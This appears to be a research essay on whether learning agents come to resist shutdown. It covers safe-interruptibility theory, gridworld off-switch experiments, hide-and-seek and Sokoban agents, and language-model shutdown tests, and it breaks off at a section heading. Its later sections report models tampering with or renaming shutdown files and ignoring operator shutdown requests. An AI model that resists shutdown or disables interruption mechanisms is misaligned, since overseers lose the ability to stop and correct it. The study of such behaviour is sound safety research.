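Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI plans using every computable hypothesis about its environment, and it must learn within one uninterrupted life. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) discusses whether AIXI, if placed in a humanoid robot with almost no initial knowledge of the world, could learn self-preservation or would need part of it to be innate.

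*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) studies agents that, given enough time, do as well as the best policy would from wherever they find themselves. To guarantee this in every environment it might face, such an agent has to keep exploring, because an action it has neglected could turn out to be better. The paper proves that the agent eventually causes every conceivable event either to happen or to become inaccessible. Its own destruction is one of those events, so it ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", the paper's term for being unable to bring about its own destruction.

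The proof assumes that the agent can't reach a situation where near-maximal rewards are guaranteed forever and it could safely stop exploring. It also covers agents that must do well in every possible environment in the long run. A coffee robot without that requirement can avoid ever trying the stairs. But its choice of which actions to leave untried must then depend on something other than its own fatal experience, such as a near miss, a model of falling or a low starting value set by its designer.

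### Interruptions that don't bias a learner

A learner can also have a trace of a threat that doesn't affect what it does. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how people could interrupt a robot repeatedly during training without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which gives the robot a reward of 0. If we ignore the step it takes to go out, a trip is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot has a reason to stay in and sort boxes, although its designers think carrying them in is more important.

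"Safely Interruptible Agents" argues that interruptions should not look like part of the task. In its scheme, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another, such as one that makes it stop moving or step back from a cliff. The learner records the action it was made to take as if it had chosen it.

We can see this in a slightly longer version of the coffee problem. The robot starts at the door and can "go" to the middle of the corridor, then "deliver" the cup for a reward of 1. On one trip in ten, someone interrupts it in the middle and makes it "stop", which ends the trip with a reward of 0. At the door, the robot can also spend one extra step pressing a button that disables interruptions. With a γ of 0.95, pressing first is worth 0.95², or about 0.90.

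A Q-learner records the interruption in its table as a 0 for "stop". Its value for "deliver" in the middle of the corridor stays at 1, because it gets the reward whenever it takes that action. It calculates the value of "go" at the door from the highest value in the middle of the corridor, which is the 1. "Go" is therefore worth 0.95, which is more than pressing the button is worth, so the robot doesn't press the button.

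Sarsa, the method that learned to keep away from the cliff edge, uses the value of the action that actually comes next, which is "stop" one time in ten. Its value for "go" is therefore 0.95 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0), or about 0.86. This is less than the 0.90 for pressing the button, so Sarsa learns to disable interruptions.

Safe-Sarsa fixes this with a small change. After an interruption, it updates the earlier value using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced action. Once exploration has faded, that action is "deliver", so the value of "go" returns to 0.95.

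| Learner | What it records on an interrupted trip | Value of "go" | Value of "press" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | "Stop", for a reward of 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Go |
| Sarsa | "Stop", for a reward of 0 | 0.86 | 0.90 | Press |
| Safe-Sarsa | "Stop", for a reward of 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Go |
| Q-learning | "Deliver", for a reward of 0 | 0.86 | 0.90 | Press |

In the last row, the shutdown deprives the agent of reward, like the switch-offs in the earlier coffee problem. The robot chooses "deliver", someone cuts the power, and no reward arrives. For the learner, this only makes delivering less reliable, so its number for "deliver" falls to 0.9, which lowers its number for "go" too. People stop the robot equally often in all four rows.

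*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) makes the same distinction, noting that if shutdown means a return of 0, an agent can usually do better by preventing shutdown or by causing it, depending on what return it would otherwise get. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) analyses an ideal reward-maximising agent for which death is a state with a reward of 0. If all its rewards lie between −1 and 0, the agent seeks death. A coffee robot that got −1 for every step and nothing for deliveries would likewise do best to let someone switch it off at once.

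Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and a learner that keeps trying every action in every state. Stopping the robot every time it reached the middle of the corridor would break the last condition, because the robot would never try "deliver" there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore make a press of the red button take effect only with some probability, which rises towards 1 as training goes on. The result holds only in the limit, so the robot could still press the disabling button early in training.

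They warn that leaving interrupted trips out of the training data, though it might seem simpler, is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, if staff mostly stop a robot when it is about to spill coffee, deleting those trips makes its driving look better than it is.

They also proved a weaker version of the result for an ideal planner that can learn to act optimally in any deterministic computable environment. They offered this as a counterexample to the worry, which they attribute to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. The result shows that a very capable planner doesn't have to resist interruption. But this planner learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. A planner that predicted future shutdowns and lost reward from them would still have a reason to prevent them.

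The Q-learner in the first row is the most relevant case for premise 3. Its table contains a trace of every interruption, in the 0 for "stop", but the robot does nothing to prevent the next one. Whether a past threat changes a learner's behaviour depends on which of the learner's stored numbers the threat changed.

### Storing food without having gone hungry

A squirrel that buries nuts before its first winter protects itself without foresight. It also has no experience of the shortage that makes the nuts useful. Food-storing animals are the best-studied case of accumulation without such experience.

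Young ravens and California scrub-jays start making the movements of hiding objects before they can retrieve a fully hidden item on their own, according to *Development of cognition in corvids*. Getting food back therefore can't have taught them those first movements, although they cache effectively only later. Adult scrub-jays keep caching even if they never recover anything, as *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* notes, and they will hide stones if they have no suitable food.

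The animal also doesn't have to predict winter to store food at the right time of year. *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* cites experiments in which black-capped chickadees hoarded more when the days got shorter. The bird can respond to the current day length, and, as with the squirrel, the trace of past winters is in its genes.

Some animals also respond to signs of predators without much experience of predators. In *Isolation rearing reveals latent antisnake behavior in California ground squirrels*, researchers played alarm calls to six squirrels caught in the wild as yearlings and six raised in a laboratory. All had spent about three years in solitary cages. After the calls, both groups looked around about equally before fully leaving their nest boxes, and more than after other sounds.

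Other experiments suggest that some birds do more than follow inherited tendencies. *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes a 2007 study in which Caroline Raby and colleagues kept eight western scrub-jays in cages with a room at each end. In the evening the birds got powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't store, and then nothing overnight. In the morning each bird spent two hours in one of the end rooms, either the one that always had breakfast or the one that never did.

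After three mornings in each room, the jays got whole pine nuts in the evening and could store them in trays of sand in either room. They stored about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, one room provided peanuts in the morning and the other dog kibble, and the jays tended to store each food in the room that usually lacked it.

Ordinary trial and error can't easily explain this. The jays had been hungry in one of the rooms, but they had never stored food there and benefited from it the next morning. Raby and her colleagues concluded that the birds were planning for the following day.

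Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, discuss an alternative suggested by the psychologist Sara Shettleworth, that jays may simply tend to store food where they have found less of it before. This would spread out their supplies, which could protect the food from thieves, without requiring the jays to plan for the future.

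Raby's design can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the room that had no food in the past is also the room where a planner would expect none. Amodio and colleagues designed a schedule that can. Nine Eurasian jays spent nine mornings rotating through three rooms while the food alternated between peanuts and macadamia nuts, so each bird found one food twice and the other once in each room. If the pattern continued, each room would next have the food the bird had found there once. A planning jay should therefore store the food it had found there twice, while a jay compensating for past shortages should store the food it had found there once.

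The jays did neither. They spread their food about evenly over the rooms, and eight of them did so again in a second experiment that alternated food with no food. This result makes it harder to treat Raby's finding as evidence of a general ability in jays, though it doesn't show what her scrub-jays were doing, since these were Eurasian jays. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that another group failed to reproduce her finding in Canada jays. Brea and colleagues point out that this group tested only six birds, which may have been too few to detect the effect.

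Brea and colleagues also show how a bird without foresight could produce Raby's result. In their main model, a built-in rule slowly raises a learned weight for storing food at whatever sites are available when the bird is hungry. Three hungry mornings in a room therefore make a simulated jay more likely to store food there, even though it has never recovered food from that room and doesn't imagine the next morning.

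They tested the model against 28 published experiments. With as many simulated birds as there were real ones, it reproduced the main statistical results about half the time. With ten times as many, it reproduced 85–90% of them. A rival model that replayed past events to plan ahead did no better. They had to adjust the model separately for each experiment, and no single version fitted all the experiments well. The result shows that jays could behave this way without planning, but it doesn't show that they don't plan.

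A designer could give the coffee robot a similar rule that raises the value of leaving a spare battery nearby whenever the robot's own battery runs low. After a few mornings of low battery, the robot would start stockpiling batteries around the office, even though it had never used a spare and had no model of what one was for.

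## What simple learning agents do in experiments

Premise 4 is that simple learners neither anticipate future threats nor remember earlier ones, and the argument's conclusion is that they don't seek power. The coffee robot does seek power in the behavioural sense, but it is an invented example with two states and a button it can press in a single step. A learner in a larger environment might never find the button.

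Between 2017 and 2019, three groups used model-free methods to train agents in environments that allowed some form of power-seeking. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments from DeepMind, includes a warehouse where an agent can disable the mechanism that interrupts it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) placed a Q-learner in an environment with an off-switch. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), from OpenAI, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek.

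| Study | Learner | γ | Longest episode | Threat during training | Protective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | Small neural networks | 0.99 | 100 steps | Half of all entries into one cell | Step on a button |
| Turner and colleagues | Table of values | 0.996 | 20 steps | Every episode | Touch the switch within two steps |
| Baker and colleagues | Larger neural network with memory | 0.998 | 240 steps | Whatever the other team has learned to do | Move and lock boxes and ramps |

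### A button in the warehouse

The DeepMind agent crosses the warehouse one cell at a time, towards a goal that gives a reward of 50. Each step reduces its reward by 1. The route passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place for the rest of the episode while it keeps losing 1 per step. The agent can prevent this by stepping on a button first, which makes the trip longer.

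Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and the button adds four. Ignoring the discount factor, a completed direct trip earns 50 − 10 = 40 and an interrupted one earns −100, so the direct route averages −30. The route through the button always earns 36.

DeepMind's researchers tried two algorithms. A2C keeps a policy and an estimate of expected reward, and makes an action more likely when the reward that follows is higher than the estimate. Rainbow extends DQN and uses a version of the Q-learning rule to learn a value for each action. Each had a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 nodes and trained for a million steps. The researchers did 20 training runs and dropped the worst quarter because A2C was unstable.

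A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow didn't. Like Sarsa, A2C learns from what actually follows its actions, including interruptions. Rainbow is indifferent to interruptions, as the theory of safe interruptibility predicts, but only because the researchers modified it to record the move the interruption forced on the agent instead of the move the agent chose.

A million steps contain at least 10,000 episodes of this length, so both agents had many chances to encounter the interruption. Both also had a γ of 0.99. Rainbow left the button alone even though it was farsighted and had experienced the threat. A2C is a counterexample to the claim that simple learners never protect themselves, if its network hadn't learned to plan. That network carried no memory from one step to the next, so anything A2C had learned about interruptions was stored in its weights.

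Another environment has a flask of whisky on the way to a gold coin worth 50. Drinking the whisky gives a reward of 5 but makes 90% of the agent's later moves random. The agent keeps running but loses most of its ability to reach the coin, so the whisky is a threat too. The Rainbow agent drinks it because its update rule values the next state as if the agent could then walk straight to the coin. When the researchers replaced that rule with Sarsa's, the agent learned to walk around the flask.

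On a simulated island where water breaks the robot and ends the episode, both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but during training they stepped into the water more than 100 times, which would have meant losing more than 100 real robots.

Agents can also learn very narrow lessons. In a fourth environment, the agent has to get past a lake of lava by a bridge. The researchers moved the bridge by one cell after training, and the average return in the new layout was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. They had learned only a route that happened to avoid the lava in the original layout.

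### An off-switch and a lookup table

*Conservative Agency* tests an agent that uses a lookup table, which makes its behavior easier to interpret than that of a neural network that might have learned to plan. In the Correction environment, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent removes the off-switch by touching it. A yellow light comes on one step before the shutdown. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, but it can't get there in time without removing the switch.

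The ordinary Q-learner disabled the switch. Like the coffee robot, it learned only from its own episodes. Some stopped early with no reward, and in others it happened to touch the switch and later reached the goal.

This is good evidence that a learner can come to disable an off-switch without foresight, but the choice was easy. The coffee robot had to weigh a lost step against a one-in-ten risk, so it pressed only if γ was above 0.9. In Correction, leaving the switch alone is worth nothing, and disabling it is worth γ raised to some power, which is above zero unless γ is zero. The result therefore doesn't show how much loss or delay a learner will accept to stay on.

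Turner and colleagues tried to stop this behaviour by giving the agent 30 extra reward functions, chosen at random, and penalising any action that changes how well it could do on them. Disabling the off-switch should carry a large penalty, because an agent that stays on can do much better on almost any reward function than one that is off.

Given this penalty, a Q-learner still disabled the off switch. The penalty compares acting now with doing nothing for one step. After one idle step the agent still has time to disable the switch, so the difference, and therefore the penalty, is small. In a simple example from the paper, the only extra reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, and the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 when γ is 0.996.

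The paper also tested five planners that had perfect models and looked nine steps ahead, each with a different version of the penalty. Two left the switch alone, because looking further ahead let them compare staying on with being off. The other three disabled it, two of them because their penalty counted only losses of ability and staying on isn't a loss. In this room, both learners without foresight disabled the switch, while whether the planners did depended on what they were penalised for. Researchers have since also used gridworlds to train agents to be neutral about shutdown.

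### Power by calculation

In other gridworld work, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, measured POWER, as Turner and his colleagues define it, for each cell of several small grids and mazes. These results are not evidence about learners, though they can look like it.

When γ is close to 0, POWER is the average of the highest reward the agent can get on its next step. In the middle of a three-by-three grid, the agent can stay or move in four directions, so it can choose among five cells. If each cell's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the highest of the five averages 5/6, which is roughly the middle cell's POWER. A corner gives the agent three cells to choose from and has a POWER of about 3/4. In a maze, POWER is about 4/5 at a junction with three exits, 3/4 in a stretch of corridor and 2/3 at a dead end. Harris's maps for a shortsighted agent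 show this order, with all the junctions at about the same level.

For a farsighted agent, the highest values on the map are in a few cells near the centre of the maze. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of exits. One junction is up to 10 steps from the agent's possible goals, and the other is up to 7. This difference matters only to an agent that gives weight to rewards that far away.

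But the maps show relative POWER. When γ is close enough to 1, an agent anywhere in a connected maze can walk to the cell with the highest reward and stay there, and the rewards along the way hardly matter. On the three-by-three grid, every cell's POWER approaches 9/10 as γ approaches 1, so the centre still has the most POWER but its lead shrinks.

Harris also looked at pairs of agents. In one maze, a sufficiently farsighted agent gained POWER from being able to trap the other in a dead-end corridor. To do so, it would have had to stand at the entrance and give up some of its own options, and on balance it was better off keeping them.

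Harris describes the results of the whole series as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. The results show which positions would be useful for many goals. However, the agents' policies came from value iteration, which computes optimal behaviour from a complete description of the environment and the rewards, so no agent learned by trial and error. The maps measure what Thorstad calls Goal Realization, but they don't show what a learner would do.

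### Losing at hide-and-seek

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek, one to three hiders and one to three seekers play in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. Agents can drag objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step, the hiders get 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite reward. During the first 96 of the game's 240 steps, the seekers can't move and nobody gets this reward.

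At first the hiders only ran away. After about 25 million games, they began to push boxes together into shelters and lock them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and climb in. About 10 million games later, the hiders were using part of the preparation time, before any seeker could move, to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.

The hiders built shelters for tens of millions of games before they learned to secure the ramps, and they learned it only after seekers had started to use them. A ramp could have got a seeker over the wall of the very first shelter, and a planner that understood the physics might have seen this at once. This history suggests that the hiders learned from the seekers' use of the ramps without foreseeing it, although someone who watched only one of these later games would probably conclude that they had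 expected it.

By 380 million games, seekers had found that they could climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter. The hiders then learned another defence, which was to lock all the boxes they weren't using. Baker and colleagues hadn't foreseen surfing either, because they had expected the contest to end when the hiders secured the ramps.

Preparing this way required a farsighted learner. With a γ of 0.998, a reward that arrives just after the 96 preparation steps is worth 0.998⁹⁶, or about 0.83, of its full value at the start of the game. With a γ of 0.9, that fraction would be about 0.00004, so the learner would gain almost nothing by locking a ramp in the opening steps.

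The hiders' network also contained an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next, so a hider could in principle keep track of a ramp after turning away from it. The researchers tested this by having agents find a box, lock it and return to where they had started. Agents that began with the skills from the last stage of hide-and-seek did 20% better than agents that began with those from the first. The hiders' weights stored what they had learned from past defeats, but the hiders may have needed their memory of the current game to apply it. The hide-and-seek experiment doesn't show whether a learner without such a memory would have secured the ramps.

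The behaviour also depended on the training setup. The value estimates used in training came from a second network that received information about the whole arena, including the parts that walls hid from the players. When the researchers limited this network to what the players could see, the hiders didn't learn to secure the ramps within the same amount of computing. In the simplest arena, which had no walls and the same starting positions every game, only the first two of the six stages appeared.

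In one variant of the game, the hiders had to keep the seekers away from 50 pellets of food. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. After about 70 billion steps of experience, the hiders instead used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The hiders got no reward for trapping seekers, only a loss for each pellet the seekers ate and a small penalty for standing near the walls. Of all the behaviors in these experiments, this one most resembles that of Russell's robot, which disables the human before fetching the coffee.

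These hiders seek power in the behavioural sense. They regularly take control of objects, and sometimes of opponents, because doing so led to reward in earlier games. A defender of premise 2 could reply that the hiders may also have learned to foresee what the seekers would do. The order of events is evidence against this, but watching the games can't settle the question, because a network could learn from defeats how ramps work and then use that knowledge to plan.

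### Plans inside a model-free network

Researchers have looked inside another network, which plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in the wrong corner is stuck and the puzzle is lost. The network had 1.29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is similar to the hide-and-seek network's 1.6 million.

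*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced this type of network, which processes the board several times before each move. It learned by a model-free method, so it was not given a model of the game. The reward was 10 for finishing a level, 1 for getting a box onto a target and −1 for taking one off, with a small penalty per step. The network coped with new numbers of boxes, and it solved more levels when it had to stand still for a few steps before its first move. Guez and colleagues took these results as a sign that it was planning. Very good rules of thumb might have produced the same behaviour, though, and no stronger evidence appeared for several years.

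Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves. They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

Each layer of the network holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict what would happen at a square from those 32 numbers alone. One probe predicted whether a box would later leave the square and in which direction the agent would push it. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. The researchers found the correct answers by letting the agent play the rest of the game and checking what it did.

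The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. A powerful enough probe could solve the puzzle by itself, in which case its success would reveal little about the network, but these probes had only 160 adjustable numbers each. When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels the network first planned a short path that ran into an obstacle, then replaced it with a longer one. Parts of the plan grew forwards from the boxes and other parts backwards from the targets, often at the same time.

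To test whether the network uses the plans found inside it, Bush and colleagues changed them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. To the squares on the short route they added the pattern that a probe reads as "the agent will never step here", and at the start of the long route they added the pattern for stepping onto it. When they made these changes in the network's third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. Changing the planned route of a box in the same way worked in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random patterns. The method was less effective in the first layer, where it worked in 56.2% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for random patterns.

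Over the first 50 million steps of training, the network began to benefit from standing still at about the same time that probes could reliably detect its plans.

Other work makes it less clear whether the network compares plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could read from the network, with more than 90% accuracy, where it would push boxes up to 50 steps ahead. But they found no sign that it scored each plan and picked the best, and concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in this sense. It may instead keep improving a single plan.

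In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied how the network builds its plans. They found sets of numbers that directly represent future moves in each direction, and connections that extend a path one square at a time. These connections encode how each action changes a position, which makes them part of a learned model of the game. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal runs back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can take over. When two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker, which is at least a crude way of choosing between them. Wiping the stored plan at each step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other stored numbers lowered it by 10.5%. The researchers found the same kind of mechanism in four more networks they trained separately.

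This network therefore has some foresight, and it seems to use it to avoid mistakes. The earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, even though each step slightly reduces its reward, and that its plan changes 60% faster while it does so. Without extra time to think, it tends to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early in levels where this can block the other boxes. A push that blocks them leaves the agent unable to finish the level, so the delay preserves its options.

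The result doesn't apply to every model-free learner. Players who don't think ahead do badly at Sokoban, and the network's repeated passes over a grid suit the problem. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a more ordinary network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

An appendix to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do research, lists features of planning in trained agents, and the list closely matches the findings of Bush and colleagues. Some of these features would be useful to check for in the hide-and-seek network, such as whether a probe can decode consequences several steps ahead and whether the plan improves as the network computes. Others, such as plans that grow backwards from targets, are specific to Sokoban.

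Calling an agent "model-free" therefore doesn't guarantee that it lacks foresight. If the A2C agent or the hiders had learned to plan, their behaviour would be compatible with premise 2, and they would be counterexamples to premise 4 only in that a simple training method had produced an agent that wasn't simple. It seems unlikely that the A2C agent learned to plan, since its network is small and its task needs only one short detour, but the hiders could plausibly have done so. Of these agents, only the Q-learner in Correction has a design that rules out planning.

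### What the experiments leave untested

None of these studies varied a learner's experience of the threat and its farsightedness separately. In the two off-switch environments, the threat was present from the first episode and every learner had a γ of 0.99 or more. Turner and colleagues did try lower values of γ for the Q-learner with the penalty, but there γ also changes the penalty. Hide-and-seek comes closest to varying experience, because the hiders played for a long time against seekers who didn't use ramps. But the hiders were still improving at everything else during that time, and γ stayed the same.

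A better experiment would train four groups of learners in the same building, with the switch either in use or idle and γ either high (farsighted) or close to zero. The experimenter would then stop all learning, start using the switch for every group, and count how many learners disable it. If the coffee robot calculation applies to these learners, only the farsighted group trained with the switch in use would regularly disable it. If the farsighted group trained with the switch idle also disabled it, the rewards they received in training couldn't explain why, and a learned planner would be a good candidate. Running the experiment with tables as well as networks would help check this explanation.

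The protective action was also easy to find in most of these environments. In Correction it takes at most two moves. A learner choosing at random among five actions would make any particular pair of moves once in 25 episodes, or about 160 times in the 4,000 episodes of random play at the start of training. In the warehouse the agent only has to step on a button. Securing the ramps was harder. The hiders needed more than 100 million games to learn it, against opponents who kept exploiting weaknesses in their play. We can infer little from these results about what a simple learner would do if disabling its off-switch took a long series of steps with no reward along the way, and nobody else in the environment was getting better at using the switch.

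## Where language-model agents fit

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools. Some of the text it produces runs as commands, and the results come back as text. It can write out a plan before acting, so it isn't a simple learner like the coffee robot. In tests since 2025, several models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, and at least three explanations are plausible.

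A language-model agent may resist shutdown by planning in text, writing that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task and then picking an action that prevents the shutdown. It may instead act from habit, because its training rewarded finished tasks and so strengthened any behavior that got past obstacles. Or it may be copying human writing, in which people and fictional machines usually try to stay alive.

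| Explanation | Staying on stops being useful for the goal | The instructions change | The model gets more room to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in text | Self-protection stops | Behaviour changes if the instruction alters the goal or adds information | More self-protection where it is useful, less where it isn't |
| Habit from training | Self-protection continues if the situation resembles training | Behaviour changes if training rewarded obeying similar instructions | Little change, unless reasoning overrides the habit |
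| Copying human writing | Self-protection continues if the scene reads the same | Behaviour changes with the role or tone, even if nothing else does | No clear prediction |

These explanations are harder to separate than the coffee robot's habits and plans. A written instruction has no effect on a lookup table, but it is part of a language model's input, so the model's habits can depend on it. If a model changes its behavior as soon as someone gives it a new instruction, it may be planning, or it may have learned a habit of following such instructions.

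### What training rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict existing text, a stage called pretraining. At each point in a document, the model gives a probability to every next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the one that actually comes next. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose a story contains the sentence "The robot disabled the switch." If the model gives "switch" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69, and if it gives 0.9, the penalty is 0.11.

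This formula doesn't depend on the effects of the model's prediction. The document already exists, so a wrong guess doesn't change the words that follow. The model may learn to compute something at one word that helps it predict later ones, but it can't make those words easier to predict by steering the text. Even a high γ wouldn't change this, because the model's outputs have no effect on its later inputs or rewards. Pretraining alone therefore gives a model no incentive to choose outputs for their effects.

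Predicting human writing well requires knowing a lot about threats and plans, so a language model can learn about both without having an incentive to use them. Such a model can still continue a story in which a machine fights to survive. If the model is connected to tools, the commands it writes for the machine may run.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks changes the incentive. A developer might ask the model to fix a program and reward it only if the program passes its tests at the end. The model writes its own commands, and each one changes the files it sees next. Training makes the actions in successful runs more likely, including early actions that earned no reward at the time.

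The coffee robot's calculation then applies to the model too. Suppose a time limit cuts off some runs before the model finishes, and the model can use a step to extend the limit. If the delay reduces reward only slightly, training will favour extending the limit once the model has tried it often enough, whether or not the model writes down a reason.

If this account is right, more reinforcement learning of this kind should lead to more self-protection. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025) compares language models trained in different ways to test whether reinforcement learning makes them more likely to pursue instrumental goals. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) classifies this evaluation as a narrow test that mixes what models can do with what they tend to choose. Comparing models from different developers also can't isolate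 the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in many other ways.

### The shutdown tests

In the best-known test, Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths questions. The models ran a command to request each question. Partway through, they received a warning that the next request would shut the machine down. A model counted as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer more questions.

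*Revisiting the shutdown problem* summarises the 2026 version of the study, which covered thirteen models. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user instructed the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

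Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda had already offered a simple explanation in July 2025, in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The user had asked the model to solve the problems and submit its answers at the end. The model couldn't submit them if it let the machine shut down, and the instructions didn't make clear whether submitting the answers or allowing the shutdown mattered more.

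They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down. With no advance warning, the model complied in 7% of runs. Most of the other runs didn't involve sabotage. Even saving its answers before making the request counted as non-compliance. When they warned the model in advance and told it to comply, it complied in 84% of runs. In the remaining runs, it sometimes tried to rename the shutdown file or make it impossible to run.

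When the instructions said clearly that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, the model complied every time, even when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown request arrived after they had submitted their answers.

A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, repeated part of this with o4-mini and Palisade's own code. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs when told to allow the shutdown, and in none of 100 with DeepMind's wording. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

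These results are good evidence against a strong drive to survive regardless of the task. They are weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because a coffee robot that protects itself only to deliver coffee also has no reason to resist after the delivery. Ambiguous instructions can explain why a model put the maths first, but not why it tampered with the shutdown file. It probably did that because staying on would let it finish the maths.

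A reader made a similar point in a comment on Google DeepMind's post, arguing that the model may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with its goal but give more weight to an explicit instruction. One of the researchers behind the post replied that a model could avoid shutdown because it would interrupt the present task, or because reinforcement learning had made the model seek its own survival in general. The researcher thought the tests supported only the first explanation, which seems right. But that explanation is enough for power-seeking in the motivational sense if the model's prediction about shutdown actually drives what it does.

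The tests also count against premise 3, that anticipating threats requires remembering earlier ones. The model reads that the next request will shut it down and infers that it won't be able to submit its answers. Like the planning robot that read a notice on the wall, it doesn't need to remember an earlier shutdown. The tests don't refute premise 2, because the models may well have anticipated the threat.

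### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

A sudden shutdown warning during a maths quiz is odd, and models may treat it as a puzzle. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) used more ordinary work, taken from recordings of agents fixing software and working at a command line, and from real conversations between developers and a coding assistant. They inserted a shutdown request at different points and recorded how a model responded. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

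The study ran 63,000 tests on seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of the software-repair tests, 3.6% of the command-line tests and 1.4% of the developer conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% in the command-line tests. These figures count asking for a delay or continuing to work as non-compliance, so they can't be compared directly with Palisade's.

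Fable 5's non-compliance rate in the command-line tests rose from 0% to 23% when it had no signature to check. It also stopped for only 1 of 32 fake shutdown requests planted in files and database query results, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. Some models that ignore a shutdown request may therefore just be cautious about who sent it. But doubt about the sender can't explain every case, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses in the developer conversations came after the model had checked the signature and found the request genuine.

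In one request, the researchers told the model that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the model's changes. This was close to the test that psychologists use on rats, because the task had lost its value and the researchers recorded the model's response before it could learn from any further results. This request produced the least non-compliance in all three settings. In the developer conversations, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop.

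The result favours planning, because a rigid habit of finishing every task should have persisted after the cancellation. But the evidence is ambiguous, because an order said to come from a human overseer produced a rate of only 0.4% in the same conversations, even though it didn't make the task worthless. Models may have learned to obey both kinds of message.

The timing of the request gives mixed evidence too. In the software-repair tests, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recording to 1.2% near the end, where more models cited being nearly finished as a reason to continue. That makes sense if a model is trying to complete the task, since few steps remain. But in the command-line tests, the rate peaked around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end.

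### When power doesn't help with the task

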